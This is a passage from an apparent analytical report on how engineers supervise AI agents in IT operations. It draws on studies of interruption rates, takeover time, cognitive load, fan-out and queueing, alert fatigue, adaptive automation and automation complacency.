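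Her search terms also describe conventional automation more than AI agents. The 189 reports therefore can't show whether an agent that can investigate would resolve some incidents that a fixed script failed to resolve, or whether it would cause new ones.

### Do experienced users supervise better?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is the largest study of how people supervise agents in everyday use. It covers interactive sessions with Claude Code, a coding tool that at the time asked users to approve each action by default.

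| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | About 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, it asks a question, or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but in January the longest 0.1% of turns lasted over 45 minutes.

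Anthropic interprets the two increases as a change of strategy: people stop approving each action and instead watch the agent and step in when needed. That is plausible, and it counts against the simplest worry, that experienced users stop paying attention. But the same numbers could arise even if no one supervises more effectively. A user who approves every action can object at the prompt, so she seldom needs to interrupt. If she turns the prompts off, she has to interrupt to make the same objections.

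Anthropic offers other explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more input, and the default settings push new users towards approval. People who reach 750 sessions are also self-selected and presumably liked the tool from the start.

The reasons for interrupting are more informative than the rate. Users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, users had enough help to continue alone. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they correct or inform the agent in about 3% of turns. Whether that is enough depends on how many turns need it, which the study does not measure.

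Anthropic found the opposite trend among its own staff. From August to December 2025, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while success on the hardest tasks doubled. Either a rise or a fall in interventions can be a good sign, because the number depends on both how often the agent goes wrong and how well people watch it.

The study shows a different style of supervision but doesn't show that this style is better, because an interruption rate, like an approval rate, doesn't measure whether people caught the harmful actions. Some evidence suggests that people rarely watch agents closely when the agents work for long periods. *AI Agent Autonomy*, a study by the vendor Jellyfish Research, reports little supervision in more than 80% of long-running turns.

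Slow supervision is also less risky in coding, because developers can usually test code before they release it. In a separate sample of agents that customers had built with its models, Anthropic judged only 0.8% of actions irreversible. Most of the coding users would therefore pass the timing test even if they reacted slowly. A payment rollback is harder to supervise because it affects customers as soon as it starts, when the engineer is probably asleep.

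Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These requests may matter more for on-call work than the interruptions, because an agent that raises its own exceptions doesn't depend on someone watching. Anthropic cautions, however, that Claude Code may not stop at the right moments.

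### Taking over

Stopping an agent can take one click, but taking over is harder because the engineer inherits a situation she did not create. Hsu and colleagues grade agents partly by what happens when they can't continue. At their tier T3, the agent calls a person, and they see the risk in that handoff. At T4, the agent puts itself into a tested safe state and tells someone afterwards. They argue that a well-designed T4 system may be safer than a T3 system that depends on an unreliable person.

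This argument is persuasive where a safe state exists. The payment agent could take the servers it had changed out of service and leave the rest alone. But stopping is not always safe. The AWS automation stopped making changes and left DynamoDB without an address.

When a person does take over, she needs to know more than what is wrong.

| What the engineer needs | In the payment incident | The likely mistake without it |
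|---|---|---|
| Current state | 16 servers on the old release, 24 on the new | She assumes all 40 are the same |
| Unfinished actions | The fifth batch is half installed | Her command conflicts with the agent's |
| Past actions, with times | The rollback began at 3:04 | She takes an effect of the rollback for the original fault |
| Other automation still running | The cluster software restarts unhealthy servers | Servers change while she is testing them |
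| Explanations already tested | Latency rose before traffic, so checkout is not the cause | She repeats the investigation |
| Deadline | The bank moves the first duplicate payments at 3:34 | She investigates for too long |
| Working access | A login that doesn't depend on the payment service | She can't get in |

The last row is easy to overlook. During the AWS outage, customers with one common type of account had trouble signing in to the management console until 1:25 a.m. Some of them presumably wanted to move their services elsewhere.

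### Measuring a takeover

Driving research has the most developed measures of takeover. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, defines takeover time as the interval between the car's request and the driver's first conscious input. The time budget is how long the driver has before the automation disengages. On this measure, a takeover succeeds if the driver responds within the budget, for example in three seconds when the budget is seven.

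But a driver who has made a first input may not yet be in control. *When Context Dominates* (2026), another driving paper, says that drivers must regain situation awareness and interpret the request as well as return to the controls, and that those who have been doing something else are less aware and respond more slowly. In IT operations, the first input is acknowledging the page, which an engineer can do half asleep. Knight's staff acted while the router was still trading, and their actions spread the fault to seven more servers.

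Operations teams would do better to measure the time to competent control. This could be defined as the time from the page until the engineer can correctly describe the system's state and has taken a useful action that she does not later have to undo. There is no agreed standard, but a team could measure this time in an outage drill.

In a simulated incident, the organizer stops the agent at a random point and pages an engineer who has not been watching. The organizer periodically asks her what is running, what has changed and what will happen next. The team records when she first answers correctly, when she takes her first useful action, and whether she does anything harmful before that. Another engineer works on the same fault without an agent. If the first engineer takes longer, the agent's earlier work has made the incident harder for a person to handle. The timing test should use the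 slowest results.

An engineer may also take over late because she hesitates. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) includes this hesitation in a mathematical model. In simplified form, the person takes over when the advantage of human control reaches *H*/*p*, where *p* is her propensity to override the machine. If *H* stays the same, someone with half the propensity waits until the advantage is twice as large. The model concerns robots and doesn't explain the hesitation, which has much to do with complacency. A drill could reveal the hesitation if the engineer has to decide for herself when to step in.

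In the same model, a person gives control back only if both sides agree. This rule makes sense for operations too. AWS did not switch its load balancer failover back on until its servers had recovered. The payment engineer who has turned off the faulty cache by hand should add the change to the agent's record before she lets the agent resume, or it may turn the cache back on.

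## How much work one person can supervise

An engineer who can safely take over one rollback may still fail when four agents need her at once. Her team therefore has to decide how many agents and alerts to assign to one person, based on how much attention each agent or alert takes.

### Measuring cognitive load

Working memory holds only about four items when a person cannot rehearse them, as Conklin, Gao and North note in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (2026). Researchers cannot count those items directly, so they infer cognitive load from what people report, how they perform and how their bodies react.

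The standard questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Hart and Staveland introduced in *Development of NASA-TLX* (1988). After a task, the person rates mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, her own performance, effort and frustration, each from 0 to 100. In the original version she also looks at all 15 pairs of these scales and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to her workload. The score is

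workload = (*w₁r₁* + *w₂r₂* + … + *w₆r₆*) / 15

where *r* is the rating on a scale and *w* is the number of times she picked that scale. Many researchers skip the pairs and average the six ratings.

| Measure | How it works | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX | She rates the task afterwards | Short peaks, and anything she has forgotten by then |
| Secondary task | She presses a button whenever a light comes on, and slower presses suggest less spare attention | Load that doesn't compete with watching for a light; the task also adds load |
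| Physiological signs | Sensors record heart rhythm, pupil size or brain activity | The cause: bright light changes pupils, and fear or coffee changes heart rate |
| Behavioural signs | Logs show slow replies, errors and unread messages | Whether a silent engineer is thinking hard or has gone to make tea |

Laboratory systems that combine several physiological signs can classify load with over 90% accuracy, according to research that Conklin and colleagues cite. But they need eye trackers and body sensors, and few on-call engineers would agree to wear the sensors at home. Rauffet (2021), in *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, combines physiological with behavioural data, which is sensible because each has weaknesses.

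Measuring only an engineer's performance reveals overload late, because she can often keep up with more work by trying harder. Her results look the same until she can't try any harder. A team could learn more from its outage drills by timing her replies to small, unrelated messages during the drill and asking her for NASA-TLX workload ratings afterwards.

### Too little work

A nearly idle supervisor can also perform badly. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments in which people watched a clock-like pointer for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half-hour.

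*Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013) describes a test closer to supervising agents, in which participants spent four hours overseeing simulated vehicles that needed their input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants were distracted for almost half of the time. But four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of it, and the runner-up, who scored 1% below the winner, did well by checking the vehicles at regular intervals. It may therefore be both unrealistic and unnecessary to demand constant attention from supervisors.

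This problem affects people on watch in an operations centre and anyone who has to monitor a long rollback live. It doesn't affect an on-call engineer who is asleep, because a page wakes her. Over months, quiet systems cause a different problem. Google warns in its handbook that engineers who are rarely on call lose touch with the live system and discover the gaps in their knowledge during an incident, and it recommends that each engineer be on call at least once or twice a quarter.

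### The fan-out estimate

Robotics researchers have a simple formula for how many machines one person can run. Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call this number the fan-out:

*F* = *N*/*I* + 1

Neglect time, *N*, is how long a robot can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time, *I*, is how long a person needs to get it working well again. While one robot works alone, the person can attend to *N*/*I* others, and the 1 in the formula counts the first robot.

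If an agent handling routine server maintenance can work for 18 minutes before it needs two minutes of an engineer's time, the fan-out is 18/2 + 1 = 10. Ten agents would take up all of the engineer's attention in each 20-minute cycle, so the estimate is an upper limit that leaves no time for anything else.

The formula also assumes that the agents are alike, work independently, and each need the engineer just as she finishes with the previous one. If the times vary randomly around the same averages, each of the ten agents waits about four minutes per request, according to a standard queueing calculation. That is twice as long as the interaction itself. The engineer is still idle about a sixth of the time because the requests come in bunches.

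*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervision of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) added such delays to a simulation of drones. The delays included the time a drone waits in the queue, the time the operator needs to reorient herself, and the time before an operator who has lost situation awareness notices that a drone requires attention. The predicted number of drones one operator could control fell by up to 67%, and loss of situation awareness caused most of the delay. Even when drones required the operator's help only in exceptional cases, the number fell by 36%.

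The neglect time for AI agents is hard to determine and changes quickly. The longest turns in Claude Code nearly doubled in length in three months, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. If each interaction takes 30 seconds, the fan-out would be 2.5 for the median turn of 45 seconds and over 90 for turns of more than 45 minutes. Neither figure is safe to use for staffing, because turn length only measures how long an agent runs before it stops, and the agent can go wrong long before then.

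The estimate no longer holds when incidents are simultaneous. Suppose the ten maintenance agents depend on the same storage system, and it fails. All ten stop within a minute, and each now needs 12 minutes of the engineer's time because she has to understand an unfamiliar state. The last one waits 108 minutes. If each agent has left something that becomes irreversible after 30 minutes, as the duplicate payments did, she can deal with only two of the ten in time. She measured how many agents she could manage on ordinary days, when they were independent, but the shared fault made them all need her at once.

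### When requests queue

Requests from many services reach an engineer at irregular times, and the delay grows much faster than the number of requests. In the simplest random-arrival model, which queueing theorists call M/M/1, requests come independently of each other, one person handles them in order, and the time each takes varies randomly around an average. Utilization, the share of time she is busy, is the arrival rate multiplied by the average handling time. The average wait before she starts on a request is

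wait = handling time × utilization / (1 − utilization)

With an average handling time of two minutes, seven more requests an hour have the following effect.

| | 20 requests an hour | 27 requests an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Work arriving each hour | 40 minutes | 54 minutes |
| Utilization | 67% | 90% |
| Average wait | 4 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Average number waiting | 1.3 | 8.1 |
| Requests that wait over half an hour | 0.4% | 20% |

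A 35% rise in requests more than quadruples the wait, even though the engineer works just as fast. At 67% utilization, she has 20 free minutes an hour to catch up after a busy spell, and at 90% she has six.

Small changes in the time each request takes matter just as much at this point. The fuller approval screens in Hossain and colleagues' study added about 20 seconds to each decision. At 27 requests an hour, that brings the work to 63 minutes an hour, so the queue grows without limit. A team that wants careful approvals therefore has to send each engineer fewer requests.

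It also helps to handle urgent requests first. If a tenth of the 27 are urgent and go to the front, they wait two minutes on average instead of 18, and the rest wait just under 20. But a person or a system has to identify the urgent ones. Tony Garcia, the security chief of a financial technology company, says in TechTarget's *The human in the loop is falling asleep* (2026) that he is building agents with different models to pick out the work that people should review.

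The model overestimates some delays. An average delay of 18 minutes would take many hours of steady traffic to develop, and an agent that stops while it waits can't send more requests, which limits the queue. The model underestimates other delays because real requests come in clusters when something breaks. It also assumes that the engineer takes the same care however long the queue is, but a person with eight requests waiting will probably hurry.

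Queues for human review already appear in coding. Tech Trenches' *If AI Writes It and Nobody Reads It, What's Your Job?* cites figures from LinearB, a vendor of engineering analytics, on 8.1 million pull requests, which are proposed code changes awaiting review. A quarter of the pull requests written by agents waited at least 17.6 hours for a reviewer, compared with at least 3.4 hours for a quarter of those written without AI. Reviewers may have been overloaded or may have put the agents' work last, and the data don't distinguish between these explanations.

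### How busy is too busy

*Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (Cummings and Guerlain, 2007) gives the best-known limit on utilization, the share of time an operator is busy. Cummings and Guerlain asked 42 US Navy personnel to redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight while doing other tasks. With 16 missiles, the participants did significantly worse on three measures of performance and had less situation awareness. Cummings and Guerlain proposed that a marked decline in performance should be expected when operators are busy more than 70% of the time.

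In the queue example, 70% corresponds to 21 requests an hour, and in the fan-out example to seven agents instead of ten. Both are reasonable starting points for a staffing plan, but the threshold comes from a military simulation with clearly defined tasks, where the software can log when an operator is handling a missile. In IT operations, an engineer may be doing her hardest work when she studies a memory graph for ten minutes without touching the keyboard, and a log would show her as idle. She could therefore have no attention to spare even when the log shows her busy only 70% of the time.

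### Managing agents at Anthropic

Anthropic's study of its own workforce, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), found that by August interactive agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. In the research organisations the ratio was 19 to one, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. The study concerns an AI company's staff and draws heavily on coding.

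These are ratios of hours worked and don't show that one person can supervise six agents well. Wilmers and colleagues describe human attention as the bottleneck. They report that employees have turned to "meta-work", which means building tools to see what agents are doing and monitoring agent pipelines.

Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that meta-work rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Because a session can last a minute or a day, these figures don't show how much time people spend managing agents. In an April staff survey, 20% said their work had shifted from doing tasks to managing Claudes, according to Infobae's *Anthropic redujo a la mitad la contratación de empleados jóvenes* (2026).

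Lorin Hochstein, a software engineer who writes about incidents, notes in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (2026) that infrastructure teams had the highest share of meta-work, at 29%. He also gives the time an employee reading 250 words a minute would need to read everything her agents write in a week.

| Group | Hours to read one week of agents' output |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
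| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

An engineer who spent a 40-hour work week only reading would get through less than a tenth of the output from a full 168-hour week. Nobody needs to read every line an agent produces, but a supervision policy can't rely on people reading all of it.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents spent 80% of elapsed session time waiting for a person. Some of that waiting probably reflects an overloaded queue, but Hochstein observes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An overnight wait does little harm when an agent is writing code, but if the agent were holding a payment rollback, customers would be unable to pay during that time.

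The more worrying finding for operations is that agents don't distinguish urgent requests from trivial ones. One Anthropic engineer compared them to children who ask for help with a juice box in the same tone as a child who has cut a finger. Drawing on Klein and colleagues' work on team players, Hochstein explains that the agents can't judge when to interrupt an engineer because they have no good model of what she is doing. Without reliable urgency labels, she can't handle the urgent tenth of requests first, so they wait with the others.

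### Alert fatigue

Alerts from monitoring systems take up some of the attention that engineers need for supervising agents. Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond less to alerts when they are frequent and most need no action. It is related to approval fatigue, but an alert usually gives the engineer only a symptom to investigate, while an approval request comes with a proposed action.

Peer-reviewed research from IT operations mostly describes the alerts themselves. *Characterizing and Mitigating Anti-patterns of Alerts in Industrial Cloud Systems* (Yang et al., 2022) analysed millions of alerts from two years at Huawei Cloud and surveyed 18 experienced engineers. It found four common defects in individual alerts: unclear descriptions, misleading severity, outdated rules, and switching on and off. Two more defects appeared only in groups of alerts, when the same alert kept repeating and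 when one fault set off alerts in many services.

Such groups can be large. *Understanding and Handling Alert Storm for Online Service Systems* (Nengwen Zhao and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that picks out representative alerts during a major failure, which cut the number an engineer had to examine by more than 98%. These studies show that many operations alerts are redundant or badly made, but they didn't measure whether engineers respond less as a result.

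Security teams have published more on how people react to alarms. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 practitioners in security operations centres and interviewed 21 for *99% False Positives* (2022). The figure in the title reflects practitioners' perceptions, not a measured rate. Most of what the practitioners called false positives were "benign triggers", in which the tool correctly detected an activity that had an innocent explanation, such as an administrator's planned login at midnight. A more accurate detector would still raise that alarm, but a list of planned work might prevent it.

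Conklin and colleagues quote larger numbers from a 2023 report by the vendor Vectra AI, in which security teams receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day, can't deal with 67% of them and consider 83% false. Vectra sells products that reduce alerts, and its numbers come from a survey, so the figures are better evidence of what security staff experience than of how many alerts are false.

A very high proportion of alerts could still be false because real attacks are rare, which is also why most of a permission classifier's blocks can be mistakes. If 100 of a million daily events are malicious, a detector that wrongly flags only 1% of the harmless ones raises 9,999 false alerts and at most 100 true ones. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a research survey, calls this base-rate problem a main cause of alert fatigue.

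The same survey proposes a formal test that identifies alert fatigue when quantities such as the share of alerts that nobody investigates exceed a limit set by each site. The test is convenient for a dashboard, but it does not distinguish fatigue from a shortage of staff. A team of two that receives 4,000 alerts on its first morning will leave most of them uninvestigated, even though it has not had time to develop fatigue.

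The best evidence on what causes the decline comes from medicine. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker and colleagues, 2017) examined three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians, whose software showed them drug alerts and reminders about recommended care. About a quarter of the drug alerts and a third of the reminders were repeats for the same patient within a year.

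Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one in the same visit, and 10% less likely with every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats. Workload, measured by the number of visits and patients, made no detectable difference. The researchers found no steady decline in responses to newly introduced reminders, which they would have expected if people simply stopped noticing a familiar message.

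If this carries over to operations, removing repeated alerts would do more than hiring another engineer to share them. It may not fully carry over. The study is observational, and a lower acceptance rate doesn't always mean worse care, because a clinician may be right to dismiss a reminder. Still, an engineer who has been alerted to the same full disk six times this week is in much the same position as a doctor who sees last month's reminder again.

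### Google's limits

*Being On-Call*, another chapter of Google's handbook, limits incidents rather than alerts, allowing at most two in a 12-hour shift. The limit is based on an estimate that each incident takes six hours on average, including finding the cause, repairing the fault, writing a report and fixing the bugs. Google wants a typical shift to have no incidents.

This limit is far stricter than the fan-out formula would suggest, because it includes the work done after service returns. If an agent shortens the hands-on repair by an hour, each incident takes five hours instead of six, and a 12-hour shift has room for 2.4 incidents instead of two. A company that expects each engineer to handle ten times as many incidents because an agent diagnoses them in minutes would have to drop or automate most of the learning that follows each incident.

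Google also caps manual work at 50% of an engineer's time, with at most 25% for on-call duty and 25% for other operational work. With two people on call at all times in week-long shifts, a team at one site needs at least eight engineers to stay within the on-call limit. *Eliminating Toil* reports that these engineers spend an average of about 33% of their time on repetitive work, but individual answers range from none to 80%, so some people are badly overloaded.

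The handbook cites no experiment to support these limits. They are a large company's working rules, and a company with three engineers can't follow them all. Their most useful feature is that when a service exceeds them, Google's operations engineers can, in extreme cases, return on-call duty to its developers until the service improves. This gives the developers, who can reduce the number of incidents, a reason to do so.

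### Moving work as load changes

A fixed limit on how much work one person supervises leaves capacity unused on quiet days and doesn't reduce the load on very bad ones. Adaptive automation moves tasks between person and machine as conditions change. For example, an agent might take over an engineer's routine tickets when a second incident starts and return them when that incident ends.

| What triggers the change | Example in operations | Weakness |
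|---|---|---|
| An event | A second incident opens | The new incident may be trivial |
| Her performance | Three requests have waited over five minutes | She has already fallen behind |
| Her physiology | Pupil size or heart rhythm suggests strain | She has to wear or sit in front of sensors |
| A model of her load | Open incidents and hours awake exceed a set score | The score may be wrong for her |
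| Her own request | She presses "take the routine work" | She has to notice that she is overloaded |

The experiments support a limited version of the idea. In *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance, situation awareness and workload in a dynamic control task*, Kaber and Endsley (2004) had people handle moving targets on a simulated display while watching a gauge. The researchers varied how much of the target task the computer did and for what share of the time. People handled the targets best with a low level of automation. Intermediate levels improved situation awareness but did not improve performance or reduce workload.

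Longer automatic periods freed attention, so people watched the gauge better. But combining the best level with the longest periods did not produce the best result, so a team can't choose each separately and expect the benefits to add up. The computer also took over for preset periods, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well a system can detect that someone needs help.

A later experiment did use workload to trigger changes in automation. In *Adaptive Automation of Human-Machine System Information-Processing Functions* (2005), Kaber, Wright and colleagues had 40 people do a simulated air traffic control task and measured their workload with a secondary task. Adaptive automation worked better than fully manual control. People adapted better when the computer carried out actions than when it did the analysis or made decisions, and the difference was clearest when they returned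 to manual control.

One explanation is that people who hand over the analysis, rather than just the typing, have to rebuild their understanding of the situation. For operations, this suggests that an agent should take over restarting servers and updating tickets for a busy engineer before it takes over diagnosing problems. The trials lasted 20 minutes each, so they can't show what happens over a night on call.

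Conklin and colleagues apply adaptive automation to security alerts on a submarine, where the crew member who watches the cybersecurity display also tracks other vessels and plans weapons. They propose estimating this person's workload without body sensors, using data the boat already records, such as its depth, the number of nearby vessels and recent manoeuvres. The system would show fewer low-value alerts as workload rises and send single highlighted steps of the AI's reasoning instead of the whole chain.

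The display could hide alerts just when an attack would do the most damage. Conklin and colleagues try to prevent this by estimating exposure to attack separately, mainly from whether the boat's outside connections are active. High exposure lowers the threshold for showing an alert, even when the crew is busy. They also want the system to keep every hidden alert for audit and make people review a sample, because a watchstander who sees only filtered alerts may begin to approve them automatically.

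This design has not been tested. Conklin and colleagues call their central claim, that such data can predict worse human review, "a falsifiable hypothesis rather than a result". Their treatment of alert volume also shows how hard the estimate is. They exclude the volume of non-cyber alerts, warning that an attacker might influence alert volume, but elsewhere list "the alert volume itself" as an input. An operations team would face the same difficulty, since a high volume of alerts may mean that the engineer is overloaded, the system is failing, or both.

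Returning work to a person is as risky as taking it away. Agents tend to hand back the hard cases, and hard cases tend to arrive together. If the payment agent takes over routine tickets during a storage failure and then stops because the tickets also need storage, the engineer gets them back half finished in the middle of the incident. A trigger that compares her measured load with a single threshold can make this worse by passing tasks back and forth each time the load crosses it.

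In a safer arrangement, the agent returns work at a lower workload threshold than the one at which it takes work, and only at a natural stopping point and after the engineer agrees. If the agent can't continue and she is still busy, it should put the task in a safe state or call a second engineer. The agent's range of permitted actions should never expand because she is busy. For example, if a database change normally needs approval, it should still need approval at three in the morning, when the only person who can give it has four other requests waiting.

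## Complacency, automation bias and loss of skill

An engineer with nothing else in her queue can still miss an agent's mistake. Suppose the payment agent has diagnosed incidents correctly for a year, then one night misdiagnoses a fault in a new release as a database problem. The engineer approves a database restart, payments stay down, and the team attributes the error to "complacency" in its report. That word could refer to at least four different failures, and a remedy for one may not fix the others.

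| Mechanism | In the payment incident | Observation that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decline: attention fades during a long watch | After two hours in front of a quiet dashboard, she no longer took in what it showed | She catches planted faults early in a watch and misses them later, with or without an agent, and a break helps |
| Reduced checking: she looks less often because the agent is usually right | She never opened the memory graph | Logs show fewer checks as the agent's record improves, and more after a visible mistake |
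| Automation bias: she follows advice despite evidence against it | She saw that memory had climbed since the release, and accepted the diagnosis anyway | She solves the same case when nobody shows her the agent's answer |
| Skill loss: she has had too little practice | She no longer knew what a climbing memory graph implies | She fails the case without the agent, though she could once solve it, and neither rest nor a warning helps |

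Reduced checking becomes automation complacency when she checks so little that she misses failures she could have caught.

A team could separate the four in an outage drill. The organizer plants a wrong diagnosis, logs which graphs the engineer opens, and a few weeks later gives her a similar fault to solve without the agent. If she never opens the memory graph, she isn't checking. If she opens it but still follows the agent, and later solves the second fault, the advice misled her. Skill loss is harder to establish because the team needs to know how well she diagnosed faults before the agent arrived, and few teams will have measured that. The log also can't show whether she read a graph or just had it open.

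Most experiments measure only one or two of these things, which is why their results are easy to misread.

### The founding experiment

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) presented what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty people used a simple flight simulation in four 30-minute sessions. They kept a target centred and managed fuel by hand while software monitored the aircraft's gauges, and they had to catch any fault the software missed.

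*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an earlier report from the same laboratory, describes the task in detail. Twenty-four adults monitored four gauges, with 16 malfunctions in every ten-minute block. Normally the software detected a malfunction, turned on a red light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to press the right key. Participants knew the software was not completely reliable.

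| Condition | Malfunctions the software caught in each block | Left for the person | How well people caught the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, high reliability | 14 of 16 (87.5%) | 2 | Poorly throughout |
| Constant, low reliability | 9 of 16 (56.25%) | 7 | Poorly throughout |
| Variable reliability | 9 and 14 in alternate blocks | 7 and 2 in alternate blocks | Over 80% after the fourth block |

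People caught far fewer malfunctions when the software's reliability was constant than when it varied. In the 1993 experiments, this difference emerged after about 20 minutes. In the 1992 experiment, the researchers switched the software off for the last 20 minutes. People who had worked with constant reliability improved but still caught fewer malfunctions than the others, even though both groups had done equally well by hand at the start.

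The 1993 paper also reports that people who had only the gauges to watch caught the software's misses very efficiently, whatever its reliability. They missed faults when other work competed for their attention. This suggests that the competing work caused the misses, because if attention had faded with time, people should also have missed faults when watching only the gauges, which was the duller condition. The sessions lasted half an hour, so they can't rule out vigilance decline over a whole night in an operations centre. But for an engineer on call, the more relevant danger is a second incident that she has to handle herself while the agent works on the first.

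The experiment also made complacency easy. The researchers had told participants to concentrate on tracking and fuel, so they were partly following instructions when they neglected the gauges. An undetected malfunction corrected itself after ten seconds. Participants got feedback when they caught a malfunction, but someone who missed nearly all of them had little reason to suspect it.

### When checking less makes sense

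Engineers don't check everything an agent does, because examining each restart as if it were the agent's first would leave no time for other work. The psychologist Neville Moray argued in the early 2000s that researchers can't call an operator complacent until they have worked out how often an ideal observer would check. If an operator checks that often and still misses a failure, the miss is due to bad luck rather than complacency.

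A simple version of the calculation is that a check is worth making when

*q* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *q* is the chance that the agent's action is wrong, *d* is the chance that the check reveals the mistake, *L* is the loss that catching it would prevent, and *c* is the cost of the check. Suppose a check takes five minutes and finds 80% of mistakes, and the agent is wrong once in 1,000 actions. The check then pays for itself only if a mistake would cost more than 6,250 minutes, or about 104 hours of work. Restarting one payment server falls far below that. Deleting a table of payment records is probably well above it.

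The weak point is *q*, because the engineer has to estimate it. If she has carefully checked 50 rollbacks and found no mistakes, she can't rule out, with 95% confidence, an error rate of nearly 6%. At 6%, the same five-minute check is worthwhile for any mistake that would lose her more than 104 minutes. The sensible amount of checking varies enormously across the error rates that 50 good rollbacks leave open, even though such a record feels solid.

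Her estimate can also go out of date when the vendor updates the model or another team changes the database. If she has stopped checking, she will find out only when a mistake does visible damage. She also needs a separate *q* for each kind of work rather than an average, because an agent that is wrong once in 1,000 routine restarts may be wrong once in five when a fault spans several services.

The engineer spends her own time on the check, perhaps at three in the morning, while a bad rollback mostly harms customers and the company. She may therefore check as much as is sensible for her but less than they need.

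So reduced checking can be rational, but the 1992 results suggest that people don't adjust it very precisely. A rational monitor should check software that misses seven faults in 16 much more often than software that misses two. Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups using each, though the groups were small enough that a modest difference could have gone undetected. But the people with the worse software left far more faults uncaught and don't seem to have responded by watching it more closely.

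### Following wrong advice

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey review the research on both problems and divide the errors that automation bias produces into two kinds. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the automation raised no alarm. For example, payment latency rises, the agent doesn't flag it, and the engineer assumes from the lack of an alert that nothing is wrong. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice from the automation, such as a recommendation to restart a healthy database.

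The review found both complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners. Simple practice did not overcome complacency. Training and instructions did not prevent automation bias, which affected teams as well as individuals. These findings suggest that three standard remedies after an incident are weak: reminding people to be careful, assigning a senior engineer, and adding a second approver.

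However, "cannot be prevented by training" is a strong claim, and it can only describe the training that researchers had tried by 2010. Telling people that software is fallible is different from letting them experience its failures. The variable-reliability group in the founding experiment received the same warning as everyone else, but they also repeatedly experienced periods when the software missed a lot, and they stayed alert.

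Parasuraman and Manzey argue that complacency and automation bias overlap, and that attention is central to both. The drill described above therefore separates them less cleanly than it seems to. After the agent has blamed the database, an engineer may open the memory graph, glance at it for signs of database trouble, see none, and move on. She has looked at the evidence, but with too little attention for it to change her mind. Whether this is a failure to check or a failure to resist advice depends partly on definitions, but a rule requiring her to open the graph would not have helped.

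### What changes as automation does more

These experiments varied how well the software did its job but kept the job the same. A team deciding how much to hand over also needs to know what happens as the software does more. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for "degree of automation"), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the lumberjack effect, named after the idea that taller trees fall harder. They argue that more automation improves performance and reduces workload while it works, but leaves people worse off when it fails, because they have lost situation awareness.

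The evidence comes from a 2014 meta-analysis led by Onnasch, which covered 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated and calculated Kendall's τ (tau), which measures how consistently two rankings agree. A τ of 1 means the measured outcome rose with every increase in automation, and −1 means it fell with every increase. The statistic shows the direction and consistency of an effect, but not its size.

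| Measure | Experiments | Average τ | Change as automation increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while automation worked | 16 | 0.51 | Better |
| Workload people reported | 12 | −0.24 | Lower, but not clearly |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | Worse, by a narrow statistical margin |
| Performance when people had to resume the work by hand | 9 | −0.34 | Worse |

The benefit of more automation is better established than the drawback. Only nine of the 18 experiments measured what happened after the automation stopped. Five of them found worse performance with more automation, two found no relation, and two found a weak relation in the opposite direction. The statistical tests were also one-sided, which makes it easier for a result in the expected direction to count as significant. It is reasonable to expect the trade-off, but these results don't show that it always occurs.

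Those nine experiments also studied one kind of failure, in which the automation broke down completely after a period of reliable work and people had to take over. That resembles an agent that halts halfway through a rollback. An agent that carries on confidently with the wrong diagnosis is a different problem, and the last row of the table provides little evidence about it.

For designers, the most useful finding is that negative effects seemed most likely when automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action. The payment agent crosses that boundary when it goes from reporting "memory has grown since the release" to recommending "roll back the release". On Zhao and colleagues' scale, the largest step comes later, when the agent gains write authority. A team may therefore feel safe because its agent can only advise, even though the advice has already started to change how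 its engineers think about incidents.

### Nuclear operators

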